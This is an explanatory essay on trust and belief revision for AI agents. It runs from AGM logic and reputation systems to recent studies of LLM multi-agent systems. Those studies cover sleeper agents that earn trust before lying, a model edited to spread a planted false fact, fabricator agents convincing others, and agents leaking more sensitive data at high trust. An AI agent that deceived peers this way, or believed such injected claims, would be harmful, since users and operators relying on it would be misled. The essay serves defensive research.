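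Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published this theory, the AGM model, in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on K. Expansion, $K + p$, adds a sentence p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes p, together with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, $K * p$, adds p but keeps the set consistent by first removing the denial of p:

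$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

A plain TELL only expands the store, which is how B ended up with a contradiction when the third party, T, denied the breeze in [2,2]. If B uses revision instead, it responds to the same lie as follows:

1. B stops believing that there is a breeze in [2,2].
2. B also stops believing that there is a pit in [2,3] or [3,2], because this and the breeze formula together imply a breeze. (B could give up the formula instead, but Gärdenfors proposed that agents keep the beliefs that explain most, such as laws of nature.)
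3. B adds that there is no breeze, and concludes from the formula that no neighbouring square has a pit.

B's beliefs are now consistent, but B has given up a true observation on a stranger's word and may walk north into the pit.

The cause is the success postulate, one of six basic requirements that the AGM model places on revision:

$$p \in K * p$$

In other words, the agent always ends up believing the new sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the most controversial of the six postulates. It makes more sense for laws than for testimony, and the AGM model grew partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's work on changes in legal codes. A new law overrides older ones because the legislature has the authority to make it, but T has no authority over whether there is a breeze. An agent that applies the postulate to testimony will believe every lie it is told, at least until somebody contradicts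 it.

B could satisfy the postulate harmlessly by treating "T says there is no breeze" as the new sentence, but it would still need a rule for when to believe T.

The AGM model can also bring a lie back after the agent has dropped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, finds out that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she had a child. Under the AGM model, the reader goes back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter, because contraction, the step that removed the belief, kept the belief that *if* Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter. This property is called recovery. Closely related models that store only a list of sentences, without all their consequences, don't have it, so they are a better choice for an agent that needs to remove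 injected facts.

### A rule that can refuse

Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, keep AGM revision but put a test in front of it. If C is the set of sentences that the agent finds credible, then:

$$K \circ p = \begin{cases} K * p & \text{if } p \in C \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent revises its beliefs if the new sentence is credible and otherwise leaves them unchanged. This definition doesn't specify which sentences are credible. One option, which Hansson and colleagues adapted from Makinson, is to choose a set of core beliefs and treat a sentence as credible unless those beliefs imply that it is false.

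Suppose B's core contains the breeze formula and everything B has sensed. T's denial of the breeze in [2,2] contradicts the core, so it isn't credible and $K \circ \neg Breeze_{2,2} = K$. B keeps its observation and stays away from both squares.

The test fails against T's other lie, that there is no pit in [2,3]. Nothing in the core implies that there is a pit there, so the lie counts as credible. B has nothing to remove, so it adds the lie and infers the false pit in [3,2], just as it did without any test. Choosing different core beliefs wouldn't help, because a core drawn from B's own beliefs can only rule out sentences that contradict something B already believes. Hansson and colleagues list as a plausible condition on C that a sentence's denial is credible whenever K doesn't imply the sentence. That seems reasonable when speakers are honest, but it lets a malicious third party decide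 what the agent believes on any question where the agent has no opinion.

C could exclude more sentences than the core beliefs require. But because C is a set of sentences, whether B accepts a sentence doesn't depend on who says it. If "there is no pit in [2,3]" is in C, B will accept it from T as readily as from Dog.

*Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) describes a softer test with a middle level of credibility. A fully credible sentence leads to ordinary revision, while a sentence at the middle level only makes the agent stop believing the opposite. A liar whose claims reach only the middle level can therefore remove beliefs from B but can't add new ones. If T's denial of the breeze were at that level, B would become unsure whether there was a breeze and could lose its reason for caution. The lie about [2,3] would have no effect at that level, because B never believed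 there was a pit there.

### Trust in a speaker about a subject

Liau's *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003) brings the speaker into the rule. Its logic has separate symbols for believing a sentence, being informed of it, and trusting someone's judgment about it. Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, restate its central axiom, which looks like this with the symbols spelled out:

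$$(Bel_i\, Inf_{ij}\,\varphi \;\wedge\; Trust_{ij}\,\varphi) \rightarrow Bel_i\,\varphi$$

Agent i believes φ if it believes that agent j has informed it of φ and it trusts j about φ. Trust plays much the same role here as "controls" does in the logic of Abadi and colleagues. B doesn't trust T about [2,3], so it no longer believes the lie that the core beliefs failed to block, but it can still learn the same thing from Dog.

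Trust in this logic applies to particular sentences. If B trusts T only about gold, and T sends a message that combines a true report about gold with a lie about a pit, B can believe the report and ignore the lie. Credibility-limited revision would have to accept or reject the whole message.

Liau also considers some optional axioms, two of which matter for security. Under symmetric trust, an agent that trusts a speaker about φ also trusts it about ¬φ. A cautious designer might not want this, because B may die if Dog falsely reports that a square is safe, whereas a false report of a pit only makes B take a detour. B could reasonably believe Dog's warnings and still want more evidence before acting on its reassurances. Under transferability, an agent that believes j trusts k about φ will trust k about φ too. If B adopts this axiom and knows that Crane trusts T, then B must trust T as well.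 In a group of such agents, one member's misplaced trust spreads to every other member that knows about it.

Dastani and colleagues point out that Liau's logic explains the consequences of trust but not where trust comes from. They suggest that an agent test a speaker with questions it can already answer. In their example, an agent needs to know an interest rate and can ask three web services that it knows nothing about. It knows the current euro-dollar exchange rate, so it asks each service for that first. If the answer is right, the agent trusts the service on financial matters generally, including interest rates; otherwise, it doesn't trust the service. Dastani and colleagues assume that the services have nothing to gain by seeming trustworthy when they aren't. Without this assumption, a dishonest service could pass the test by giving the correct exchange rate and then lie about the interest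 rate.

An agent may also trust a speaker to make some distinctions and not others. In *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, Booth and Hunter (2018) describe a receiver that groups together the situations a speaker can't reliably tell apart, and weakens the speaker's reports accordingly before revising its beliefs. Suppose B trusts Dog to tell dangerous squares from safe ones, but not to tell a pit from the wumpus. When Dog reports a pit in [2,3], B concludes only that [2,3] is dangerous. If B doesn't trust T to distinguish any situations, everything T says weakens to a statement that is true in every situation, so B learns nothing from it. Booth and Hunter also prove that speakers can manipulate this kind of rule, because speakers sometimes have an incentive to mislead.

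### The acceptance test in AgentSpeak

In AgentSpeak's formal semantics, an agent makes a similar decision when a message arrives. It applies a function called SocAcc, for "socially acceptable", to the sender, the type of message and the content, and discards the message unless the function returns true. The same test applies to answers the agent has asked for, so B can ask T a question without having to believe the reply.

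Because SocAcc depends on both the sender and the content, a programmer can use it to express something close to Liau's trust. It might accept "square [2,3] is clear" from Dog and reject the same sentence from T. For a request, it might check whether the sender has enough authority over the agent. But in the semantics, the programmer writes SocAcc in advance and it doesn't normally change while the agent runs, so if Dog turns dishonest, B will keep accepting its messages.

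Jason's *Class Agent*, the documentation for the class that defines an agent, describes SocAcc as a method named `socAcc` that takes a message and returns true or false. It doesn't specify which messages the default version accepts, so a programmer who wants a filter should write one. Another method, `brf`, revises the agent's store whenever the agent adds or removes a belief. A programmer could therefore use `socAcc` to decide whether to accept a sender's messages on a subject, and `brf` to apply a rule like credibility-limited revision to the accepted messages.

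A programmer can also have the agent accept a message but restrict when the agent acts on it. A plan can depend on one particular source, as in the firefighting example, or on several. A plan for responding to cheating might require `cheating(Person)[witness1, witness2]`, which a report from one witness doesn't satisfy. The agent then remembers T's claim but doesn't act on it unless somebody else reports the same thing.

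### Keeping both sides of a contradiction

Nuel Belnap took a different approach in 1977. He imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several people who are generally trustworthy but sometimes wrong. If two disagree, the computer may have no way to tell who is right. Belnap proposed that it record what it has been told about each sentence, using four values: told true, told false, both, and neither.

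If T has told both of its lies, and B counts its own senses as an informant, B's records look like this:

| Sentence | What B has been told | Value |
|---|---|---|
| There is a breeze in [2,2] | True by its senses, false by T | Both |
| There is a pit in [2,3] | False by T | Told false |
| The gold is in [1,1] | Nothing | Neither |

Belnap's rules for combining sentences keep the contradiction about the breeze from affecting what B concludes about the gold. An "or" sentence counts as told true if at least one of its parts does, so the breeze alone makes "there is a breeze, or the gold is in [1,1]" count as told true. But B can't combine this with "there is no breeze" to conclude that the gold is in [1,1], as it could in classical logic, because being told that there is no breeze doesn't cancel having been told that there is one. When asked, B can report that its information about the breeze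 conflicts and that it has no information about the gold.

With this protection, B can no longer infer a pit in [3,2] by ruling out [2,3]. It can conclude only that either there is a pit in [3,2] or its information about [2,3] is contradictory. This keeps B from deriving a second falsehood when the report about [2,3] is a lie, but it also stops B from learning where the pit is when the report is true.

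The four values don't help B against a lie that nobody contradicts. T's claim about [2,3] gets the value "told false", just as an honest report would. The values also don't show who told B what, so B also needs source labels to settle the conflict about the breeze.

### Should an agent start out trusting or doubting?

All these rules need a starting point for speakers the agent knows nothing about, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what it should be. David Hume held in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that testimony is evidence only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. On his view, a hearer needs some evidence that a speaker is reliable before believing them.

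Thomas Reid disagreed in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), arguing that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He reasoned that if belief in testimony came from experience, small children would be the most sceptical people, but they are the most credulous. He thought experience mainly teaches us when not to believe someone.

Hume's requirement is hard to meet in full. Nobody has checked more than a small share of what they have been told, and the checking itself often relied on other testimony. Crane is an extreme case because it has no senses, so it can't compare Dog's reports with anything until it has risked its life on one of them.

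Reid's default has a different weakness: it works only if most speakers are honest. Reid was describing people, so he could pair the tendency to believe with a tendency to tell the truth. The designer of a forum that any program can join has no reason to expect honesty. Trust by default is easier to defend in a closed team whose members have the same owner and authenticate their messages, but even there it doesn't protect against a member that lies.

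Reid's view allows an agent to reject some of what it is told. Diller's *Everyday belief-acquisition* treats believing others as a rule with exceptions and studies what makes a listener override it. Dan Sperber and colleagues go further in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), arguing that if listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile, and communication would break down. People still find listening worthwhile, so they must have ways of filtering what they hear. According to Sperber and colleagues, they assess the speaker's competence and good will, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. People can do this filtering after they understand a claim and before they accept it, but agents that share knowledge directly have no gap between those two steps.

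However, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people are poor at detecting deception, overestimate their ability to do so, and tend to assume that whoever gives them information is trying to help. An agent designed to copy human vigilance would have the same faults.

An agent could avoid the problem by refusing all testimony. In credibility-limited revision, this means leaving C empty, so that $K \circ p = K$ for every p. No liar could change such an agent's beliefs, but neither could a teammate with good news or an urgent warning. Crane would never leave its first square. B would have to visit every square itself, which is more dangerous than asking Dog, and two agents that each knew half of a proof would never complete it. Hansson and colleagues consider a condition on C that rules out this policy. It requires that, for any sentence, either the sentence or its denial be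 credible, so the agent has to be open to at least one answer to every question.

### A belief layer for language-model agents

Language-model agents don't usually have a separate step in which the program decides what to believe. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding one. Its system, EB-MAS, stores an agent's beliefs in a graph outside the model. For each belief, it records how strongly the agent holds it, how uncertain it is, what evidence supports it, how reliable the source is, and how open the belief is to manipulation. Li and colleagues use "belief" to mean a stored commitment that can influence what the agent does, and they don't claim that language models believe things as people do.

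A language model first reads each incoming message and extracts a claim, the evidence offered for it, and the change it would make to the graph. The program then checks the sender's identity, the timestamps and signatures, and where any stored material came from. It traces the evidence back to its original sources, so that five documents copied from one web page don't count as five sources. It also checks whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the claim fits the existing graph. Finally, the program accepts the change, reduces its size, holds it for verification or rejects it.

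One of the scores that the program uses compares the quality of the evidence with the pressure to believe. With e for how well the evidence supports the claim and s for the reliability of the source, both from 0 to 1, the quality q and the mismatch m are:

$$q = \alpha e + \beta s, \qquad m = (1 - q)\,\max(r_{int}, r_{coord})$$

The weights α and β add up to 1, and α is larger. $r_{int}$ measures pressure within the message, such as urgency, emotional language or appeals to authority, and $r_{coord}$ measures signs that several speakers are working together. Suppose α is 0.7 and T offers almost no evidence, so that e is 0.1, s is 0.2 and the quality is 0.13. The mismatch is 0.78 if T writes in a panic and the pressure is 0.9, but only 0.09 if T makes the same claim calmly and the pressure is 0.1. This score catches pushy liars much better than calm ones. A separate rule has to stop calm liars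 by rejecting any change whose evidence falls below a minimum standard.

Even an acceptable change can't exceed a limit:

$$\text{limit} = \eta\, Q\,(1 - u)(1 - r_{int})$$

Here η is a constant, Q summarises how good and how independent the evidence is, and u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim. The more uncertain the agent is, the less it can change its mind. This protects the gaps in its knowledge that credibility-limited revision can leave open, but also slows learning where the agent has most to learn. If an agent were completely uncertain about [2,3] (u = 1), no evidence could change its belief.

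Li and colleagues have tested a prototype. The test closest to fact injection used an agent running GPT-4o-mini over four rounds of messages. Some attacks repeated claims that all went back to one source, while others made a series of small changes that together went beyond the evidence. The researchers matched the attacks with genuine updates that had the same number of apparent sources and the same declared reliability. They counted how many unsafe updates entered the store, and how many genuine ones each defence blocked after the agent had approved them:

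| Defence | Unsafe updates stored (of 240) | Genuine updates blocked (of 219) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| Accept only verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier using provenance | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without two of its checks | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

The two checks trace claims to a common source and compare the agent's accumulated commitment with its accumulated evidence. EB-MAS succeeded here with these checks, but without them it did no better than no defence. The remaining checks could do little to distinguish the attacks from genuine updates, because both looked equally well supported.

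The other tests are less informative about injected facts. In one, attackers tried in 400 cases to make an agent choose a harmful tool. The agent did so in 6.5% of them without a defence and in none with EB-MAS, but a simple list of trusted tools worked just as well. Another test measured whether EB-MAS could block deceptive answers from a model that handles images and text. EB-MAS reduced the share of unsafe answers from 68% to 8% and wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless cases in the larger version of the test. A language model acting as the only filter let through fewer unsafe answers, about 4%, but blocked a quarter of the harmless cases.

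Li and colleagues leave forged provenance, corrupted registries and attacks on the construction of the graph for later tests. These attacks matter because the program can trace a claim to its source only if the records are genuine, and it can judge the evidence only if the language model extracted it correctly from a message that the attacker may have written. They also treat the truthfulness of sources as a separate question, so a previously reliable source could still get its first lie into the store by backing it with convincing evidence.

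## Can an agent learn whom to trust?

Liau's logic and AgentSpeak's acceptance test stay the same whether Dog turns out to be right or wrong. B could instead count how many of each speaker's reports turn out to be true or false, and use the count to decide how far to believe the next one. This works well against speakers that are careless or lie regularly, but much less well against a speaker that tells the truth until it has enough to gain from lying.

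### How far one report should move a belief

Suppose Dog tells B that there is no pit in [2,3]. Call this claim p. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, gives B's new odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(p \mid \text{report})}{\Pr(\neg p \mid \text{report})} = \frac{\Pr(p)}{\Pr(\neg p)} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{report} \mid p)}{\Pr(\text{report} \mid \neg p)}$$

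The last fraction measures how many times more likely Dog is to say p when p is true than when p is false. If Dog says "no pit" for 90% of the squares without a pit and, by mistake, for 30% of the squares with one, the fraction is 3. If B gave p a 50% chance before the report, the odds of p rise from 1 to 3, which is a probability of 75%. If B gave p only a 10% chance, the same report raises it to 25%.

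If T says "no pit" about every square, the fraction is 1 and B's belief doesn't change. This fixes a weakness in credibility-limited revision, where B accepted T's claim about [2,3] because B had no opinion of its own. If T says "no pit" more often when there is a pit than when there isn't, hearing it makes B more confident that there is a pit. So a liar has to tell the truth much of the time for B to believe it.

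### Estimating reliability from a track record

B still needs to know how reliable Dog is. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a simple way to estimate this, which they designed for online marketplaces. B counts the reports that turned out true, r, and the reports that turned out false, s:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{r + 1}{r + s + 2}$$

The formula assumes that B at first considers every level of reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each report changes these probabilities, and the estimate is the mean of the resulting beta distribution. A speaker with no history gets 0.5. After one true report it gets 0.67, and after seven true reports and one false one it gets 0.8.

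The estimate is the probability that Dog's next report is true, provided the report resembles the earlier ones. If Dog says something far less plausible than usual, B should go back to Bayes' theorem, which needs two rates instead of one. B can estimate both with the same formula by keeping separate counts for squares that turned out to have pits and squares that didn't.

In either case, B has to find out afterwards whether each report was true. Crane has no senses, so it can count only the reports it has acted on and survived. A false report that nobody checks doesn't lower anyone's estimate.

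### Asking others about a speaker

B can learn faster by also using other agents' experience. Jøsang and Ismail add up the counts that different agents report, giving less weight to agents with poor reputations. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) describes a more careful method. B first calculates its confidence, which is the probability that a speaker's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of B's estimate, and asks other agents only if this is too low.

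Simply adding up their answers would be risky, because an informant can make up as many observations as it likes. In one of Teacy and colleagues' examples, about 800 observations give an agent an estimated reliability of 0.66. One informant that claims about 10,000 observations, half of them good, lowers the combined estimate to 0.51.

TRAVOS therefore checks informants against what happened later. Suppose Crane tells B that T's reliability is 0.95. B looks up the earlier occasions when Crane gave someone a similarly high rating, and counts how often those agents then behaved well towards B. From this it calculates the probability ρ that Crane's rating is accurate, and moves the rating E towards the neutral value of 0.5:

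$$\bar{E} = 0.5 + \rho\,(E - 0.5)$$

If ρ is 0.2, Crane's 0.95 becomes 0.59. TRAVOS also reduces the number of observations that the rating stands for, so an informant with a bad record can't make up for it by claiming a huge number of observations.

Teacy and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 informants. When half the informants lied, TRAVOS still estimated the providers' reliability better than a consumer who rated every provider 0.5. It did at least as well as a version of the beta system extended to discard unusual opinions, and its estimates improved with more experience of the informants. When every informant lied, both systems did worse than rating every provider 0.5, although TRAVOS's errors were smaller.

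The liars in this test were easy to learn about because they always gave the opposite of the truth. TRAVOS also assumes that agents' behaviour doesn't change over time, an assumption that Teacy and colleagues acknowledge is often unsafe.

### Saving up trust for one lie

Suppose T makes 18 true reports to B about squares that don't matter much. B's trust estimate for T is now 19/20, or 0.95. T then tells B that the square with the pit is safe. If B survives and records the lie, the estimate falls only to 19/21, or about 0.90. T would have to lie 18 times before B rated it no better than a stranger.

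Jøsang and Ismail knew of a case like this. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings from honest sales and from rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Tests of trust systems have often missed such attacks. In the abstract of a talk for the University of Waterloo's *AI seminar* (2008), Reid Kerr complained that researchers often test these systems against simple agents that cheat at random, and seldom ask whether a motivated attacker could defeat them. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that an agent that alternates between cooperating and cheating can always find a cycle that lets it forever exploit any of four well-known kinds of trust model, including probabilistic ones.

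B could respond more sharply to lies, but every way of doing this has a cost:

- B can give old reports less weight. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor each time a new report arrives. With a factor of 0.9, T would reach 0.90 after 18 true reports and drop to 0.81 after the lie. But B would forget lies as well as truths, and no speaker could ever score above 0.92.
- B can count each lie several times. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, count failures three times, which would bring T down to 0.83. An honest speaker with an imperfect sensor suffers too. If it is right 90% of the time, its score settles at 0.75.
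- B can make trust harder to regain each time. In Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, a cheat needs more good behaviour in every cycle, so no fixed cycle works forever. An honest agent that keeps making occasional mistakes would presumably face the same rising price.

All three work only after B has caught a lie, and T may need only one lie to succeed. The risk of losing B's trust deters a speaker that expects to benefit from that trust later, but a third party that wants B in the pit doesn't need B's trust once B has fallen in.

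A sleeper agent is a language-model agent that cooperates at first and acts maliciously later. *DynaTrust* (2026) combines Bayesian trust scores with votes by expert agents to detect sleeper agents. Its stated limitations are that malicious experts who dominate a subject could vote for one another, and that the scoring and voting add delay and computation.

### New names and slander

Once B has caught T, T can come back under a new name, U. A speaker with no history starts with a score of 0.5, so any liar below that gains by changing its name. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, calls this whitewashing. Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents can't change identity. Such (2013) objects in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* that this assumption fails in real use, because an agent with a bad reputation has good reason to start again. Signatures don't help,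 since U can sign its messages with a new key.

The usual remedy is to give newcomers a low score that rises as they make true reports. B might start them at 0.2 by using $(r+1)/(r+s+5)$, so that a speaker needs three true reports to reach 0.5. A liar then gains little from a new name unless its old score was very low. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a similar convention, in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. This can sustain a good deal of cooperation, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers. In the cave, B would ignore a newcomer's true warning about a pit.

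A forum could instead tie each account to something expensive to replace, such as a verified owner or a deposit. That keeps out some honest agents, and a rich attacker can still pay. (An attacker with many names can also use them all at once to support the same claim, which raises separate problems.)

T can also attack Dog's reputation. If T tells everyone that Dog's last 50 reports were false, an agent that adds up counts will stop believing Dog, and may then ignore the one speaker who would have exposed T's lie about [2,3]. TRAVOS limits this by checking whether T's earlier complaints were accurate. But T can build a record as an accurate critic, just as it can build one as an accurate reporter of pits, and then slander Dog. B could protect itself from slander by judging speakers only from its own experience, but then it could identify a liar only after that liar had lied to it.

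T could damage Dog more subtly by giving it false information that Dog honestly repeats. B would then count the falsehood against Dog unless B had a record of where Dog got the claim.

### On which subject, and for what stakes?

A speaker's record on one subject may be a poor guide to its reliability on another. Teacy and colleagues advise treating different kinds of obligation separately, because an agent may behave differently when asked for a different service. This would have helped the agent in Dastani and colleagues' example, which trusted a web service about interest rates because the service had given the right exchange rate.

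However, separate records accumulate evidence more slowly. If T's 18 true reports comprised six about gold, six about pits and six about the wumpus, B would rate it 0.875 on each subject instead of 0.95 overall. Dividing the subjects more finely makes it harder for T to use trust earned on one subject to mislead B on another, but B also takes longer to learn that Dog is reliable.

The stakes determine how much trust B needs before it acts. Suppose B can enter [2,3] on T's word or take a detour and lose 10 points. Dying loses 1,000 points, so B should take the detour unless the chance of a pit is below 1%. If B's estimate for T is 0.95, the chance is 5%, which is too high. A speaker with no false reports would need more than 98 true ones before B should take the risk on its word alone.

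Second, a speaker may be honest about minor things because they are minor. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. If each of T's 18 minor truths counts for only a tenth of a report, the estimate for T is 2.8/3.8, or 0.74. T can then no longer gain much trust from minor truths, but neither can Dog, and B learns most about a speaker when B has the most to lose. B can avoid that risk only if it can check an important claim without relying on it. For example, it could test T's claim about [2,3] by going to [3,1]. If it felt no breeze there, [3,2] would have no pit, so the breeze in [2,2] would have to come from a pit in [2,3].

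### Teaching language models to use a speaker's history

A language model needs a program to keep counts for it, but it can read a record of what other agents have said. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that models made little use of such a record. They trained small models to answer questions after seeing five earlier rounds and the answers of two other agents, one always right and the other always wrong. Then they swapped the two agents' behaviour for the final question.

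When one model could see the agents' reasoning on mathematics problems, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. A model that relied on the agents' history should have accepted the formerly reliable agent's wrong answers, so this one had evidently learned to judge the current answers and ignore the history. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7%.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, has two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and summarizes how reliable each agent has been. In the second, it sees this summary, the new question and the agents' current answers. Because the model writes the summary before seeing the current answers, a persuasive answer can't influence it. For two small models, Zhou and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. In one version of the method, the model names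 the most reliable agent and is rewarded during training for naming the right one.

In the hardest test, one of four agents was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. The agents gave their answers without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, for the version in which the model writes a free-form summary. In the last column, the agent with the good record gave a wrong answer.

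| Model | Alone | With agents' answers, no history | With history | With history, trusted agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

History helped all four models. The trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored a Qwen model about eight times its size, which had no history and scored 75.6%. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the other agents were ordinary models trying to answer correctly. The test sets were small, so each question in the table is worth more than a percentage point.

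The history didn't mark which answers were correct, so the model had to work that out itself. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash identified the reliable agent 97.8% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the small Qwen 3-8B did so 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model may therefore have the most trouble judging a speaker's record on the subjects where it needs help.

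The last column shows the attack in which an agent builds up trust before misleading the others. Five good rounds were enough. Gemini 3 Flash did far worse than it would have alone. GPT-5-mini lost little, but it had also gained little from the history. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it was better at checking answers for itself. As they say, the large drops prove that the method makes models use the history. They also warn that models may rely too much on agents with good records that later fail or become compromised, and that trust mechanisms could themselves be used to manipulate models.

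### When trust weakens other precautions

An agent that trusts another may give it more information as well as believe it. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They named the problem the trust-vulnerability paradox, meaning that trust helps agents cooperate but also exposes them to more harm.

They ran 1,488 conversations in 19 invented scenarios. In each, one agent held sensitive information and another asked for help with a task. A project manager might need a team's total payroll, for example, but not anyone's individual salary. The researchers set the first agent's trust to low, default or high, and measured the share of conversations in which it revealed more than the task required:

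| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this increase comes from the design, since the trust setting controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. The evidence for the other half of the paradox, that trust improves the work, is even weaker. Xu and colleagues say that Llama's task success rose from 0.05 at low trust to 0.71 at high trust, but these are the same numbers as its rates of over-exposure, and the graph they cite plots exposure. An agent that relaxes its checks on what it reveals might also accept false facts more readily, but their experiments measured only leaks.

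Dividing the sensitive information among several agents cut Llama's over-exposure at high trust from 71% to 38%, and adding a guardian agent to check disclosures cut it to 36%. Both defences required extra messages and time, and they raised Llama's over-exposure at low trust to 15% and 9%, respectively.

Nipu and colleagues propose to break the paradox by separating an agent's permissions from its general good behaviour. Their program keeps five trust scores for each agent, one of which covers whether its claims are reliable. It combines them so that the weakest score dominates:

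$$\Phi = \Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i\, T_i^{\,-6}\Big)^{-1/6}$$

Here $T_i$ are the scores, after the program has lowered any score that depends on a weak one, and $\alpha_i$ are weights that add up to 1. Two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to about 0.34, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6. So an agent can't make up for false claims by being pleasant to work with. If the combined score falls below the threshold for a permission, the program withdraws that permission.

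Nipu and colleagues tested this in a numerical simulation without language models. A sleeper agent behaved reliably for 80 steps, then began making mostly false claims while still acting cooperatively. The program withdrew the agent's high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest agents lost the same permission.

The result assumes that at every step the program gets an informative signal about whether the agent's claims are reliable. The simulation generated this signal automatically, but a real system would need some way to check the claims. Even with such a check, a sleeper that keeps its permission for three more steps has time to tell the one lie it had planned.

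## If many agents repeat a claim, is it more likely to be true?

A track record can't protect B from a speaker that earns trust so that one lie will be believed, so B might ask several agents before it enters the square [2,3]. If five agents had each looked into the square and seen no pit, their reports would be much better evidence than one report would be. But agents also pass on what others have told them, so all five may be repeating a single lie.

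### One altered agent in a group chat

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, by Ju, Wang and colleagues, describes an early experiment in which an attacker supplies one agent to a platform that hosts many. The platform writes every agent's instructions, so the attacker can't tell its agent to lie but can alter the agent's model beforehand.

Ju and colleagues did this in two steps. First they trained the model to prefer long answers full of evidence, even invented evidence, to short ones. Then they edited one of its layers to replace a single fact, so that the model would say, for example, that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football. The changes barely affected the model's score on a general-knowledge exam, so a test of ability wouldn't have exposed them.

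The altered agent joined four unaltered ones for three rounds of chat, in which every agent saw every message. The unaltered agents almost never gave the false answers on their own, but after the chat they did so 38% to 51% of the time on one set of 1,000 facts and 22% to 43% on another, depending on the model. The rate rose as the conversation went on. Training the altered agent to supply evidence raised acceptance on the first set from 23% to 42% with one model, Vicuna, but added less than four percentage points with the other two.

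Ju and colleagues also saved the chats in a searchable store and later questioned unaltered agents that no longer had the conversation in view. Given passages from the store, these agents still gave the false answer 27% to 51% of the time on the first set. The stored chats could therefore mislead agents even when the altered agent was absent.

### Newer models and a shared web

Those models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including some of the leading commercial ones, without altering them. They instructed one agent, the fabricator, to promote a false claim to five honest agents. They used 540 claims, ranging from plausible to impossible, that some invented thing belonged to some category.

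In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a simulated web, read its neighbours' messages, and decided whether to accept the claim, reject it or remain uncertain. It then updated a private memory. The fabricator published a supporting article every round, and so did any honest agent that had accepted the claim. Later searches could return all these articles. The table gives the percentage of claims that honest agents accepted, averaged over three ways of connecting the agents:

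| Model | Asked alone | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

The newest commercial models accepted the fewest claims, but still more than a third. Size alone didn't help, since the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one.

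These results can't show whether models have become more or less gullible since the earlier experiment. In that experiment, Ju and colleagues planted claims that contradicted facts a model might know. In the newer study, nothing on the simulated web mentioned the invented things until the fabricator wrote about them, so the agents, like B with [2,3], had no opinion and no evidence against the lie.

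Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing, so the fabricator's own messages and articles were enough to convince them. In a test with two small models, Yu and colleagues also withdrew the fabricator halfway through, while the articles and the agents' memories remained. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point.

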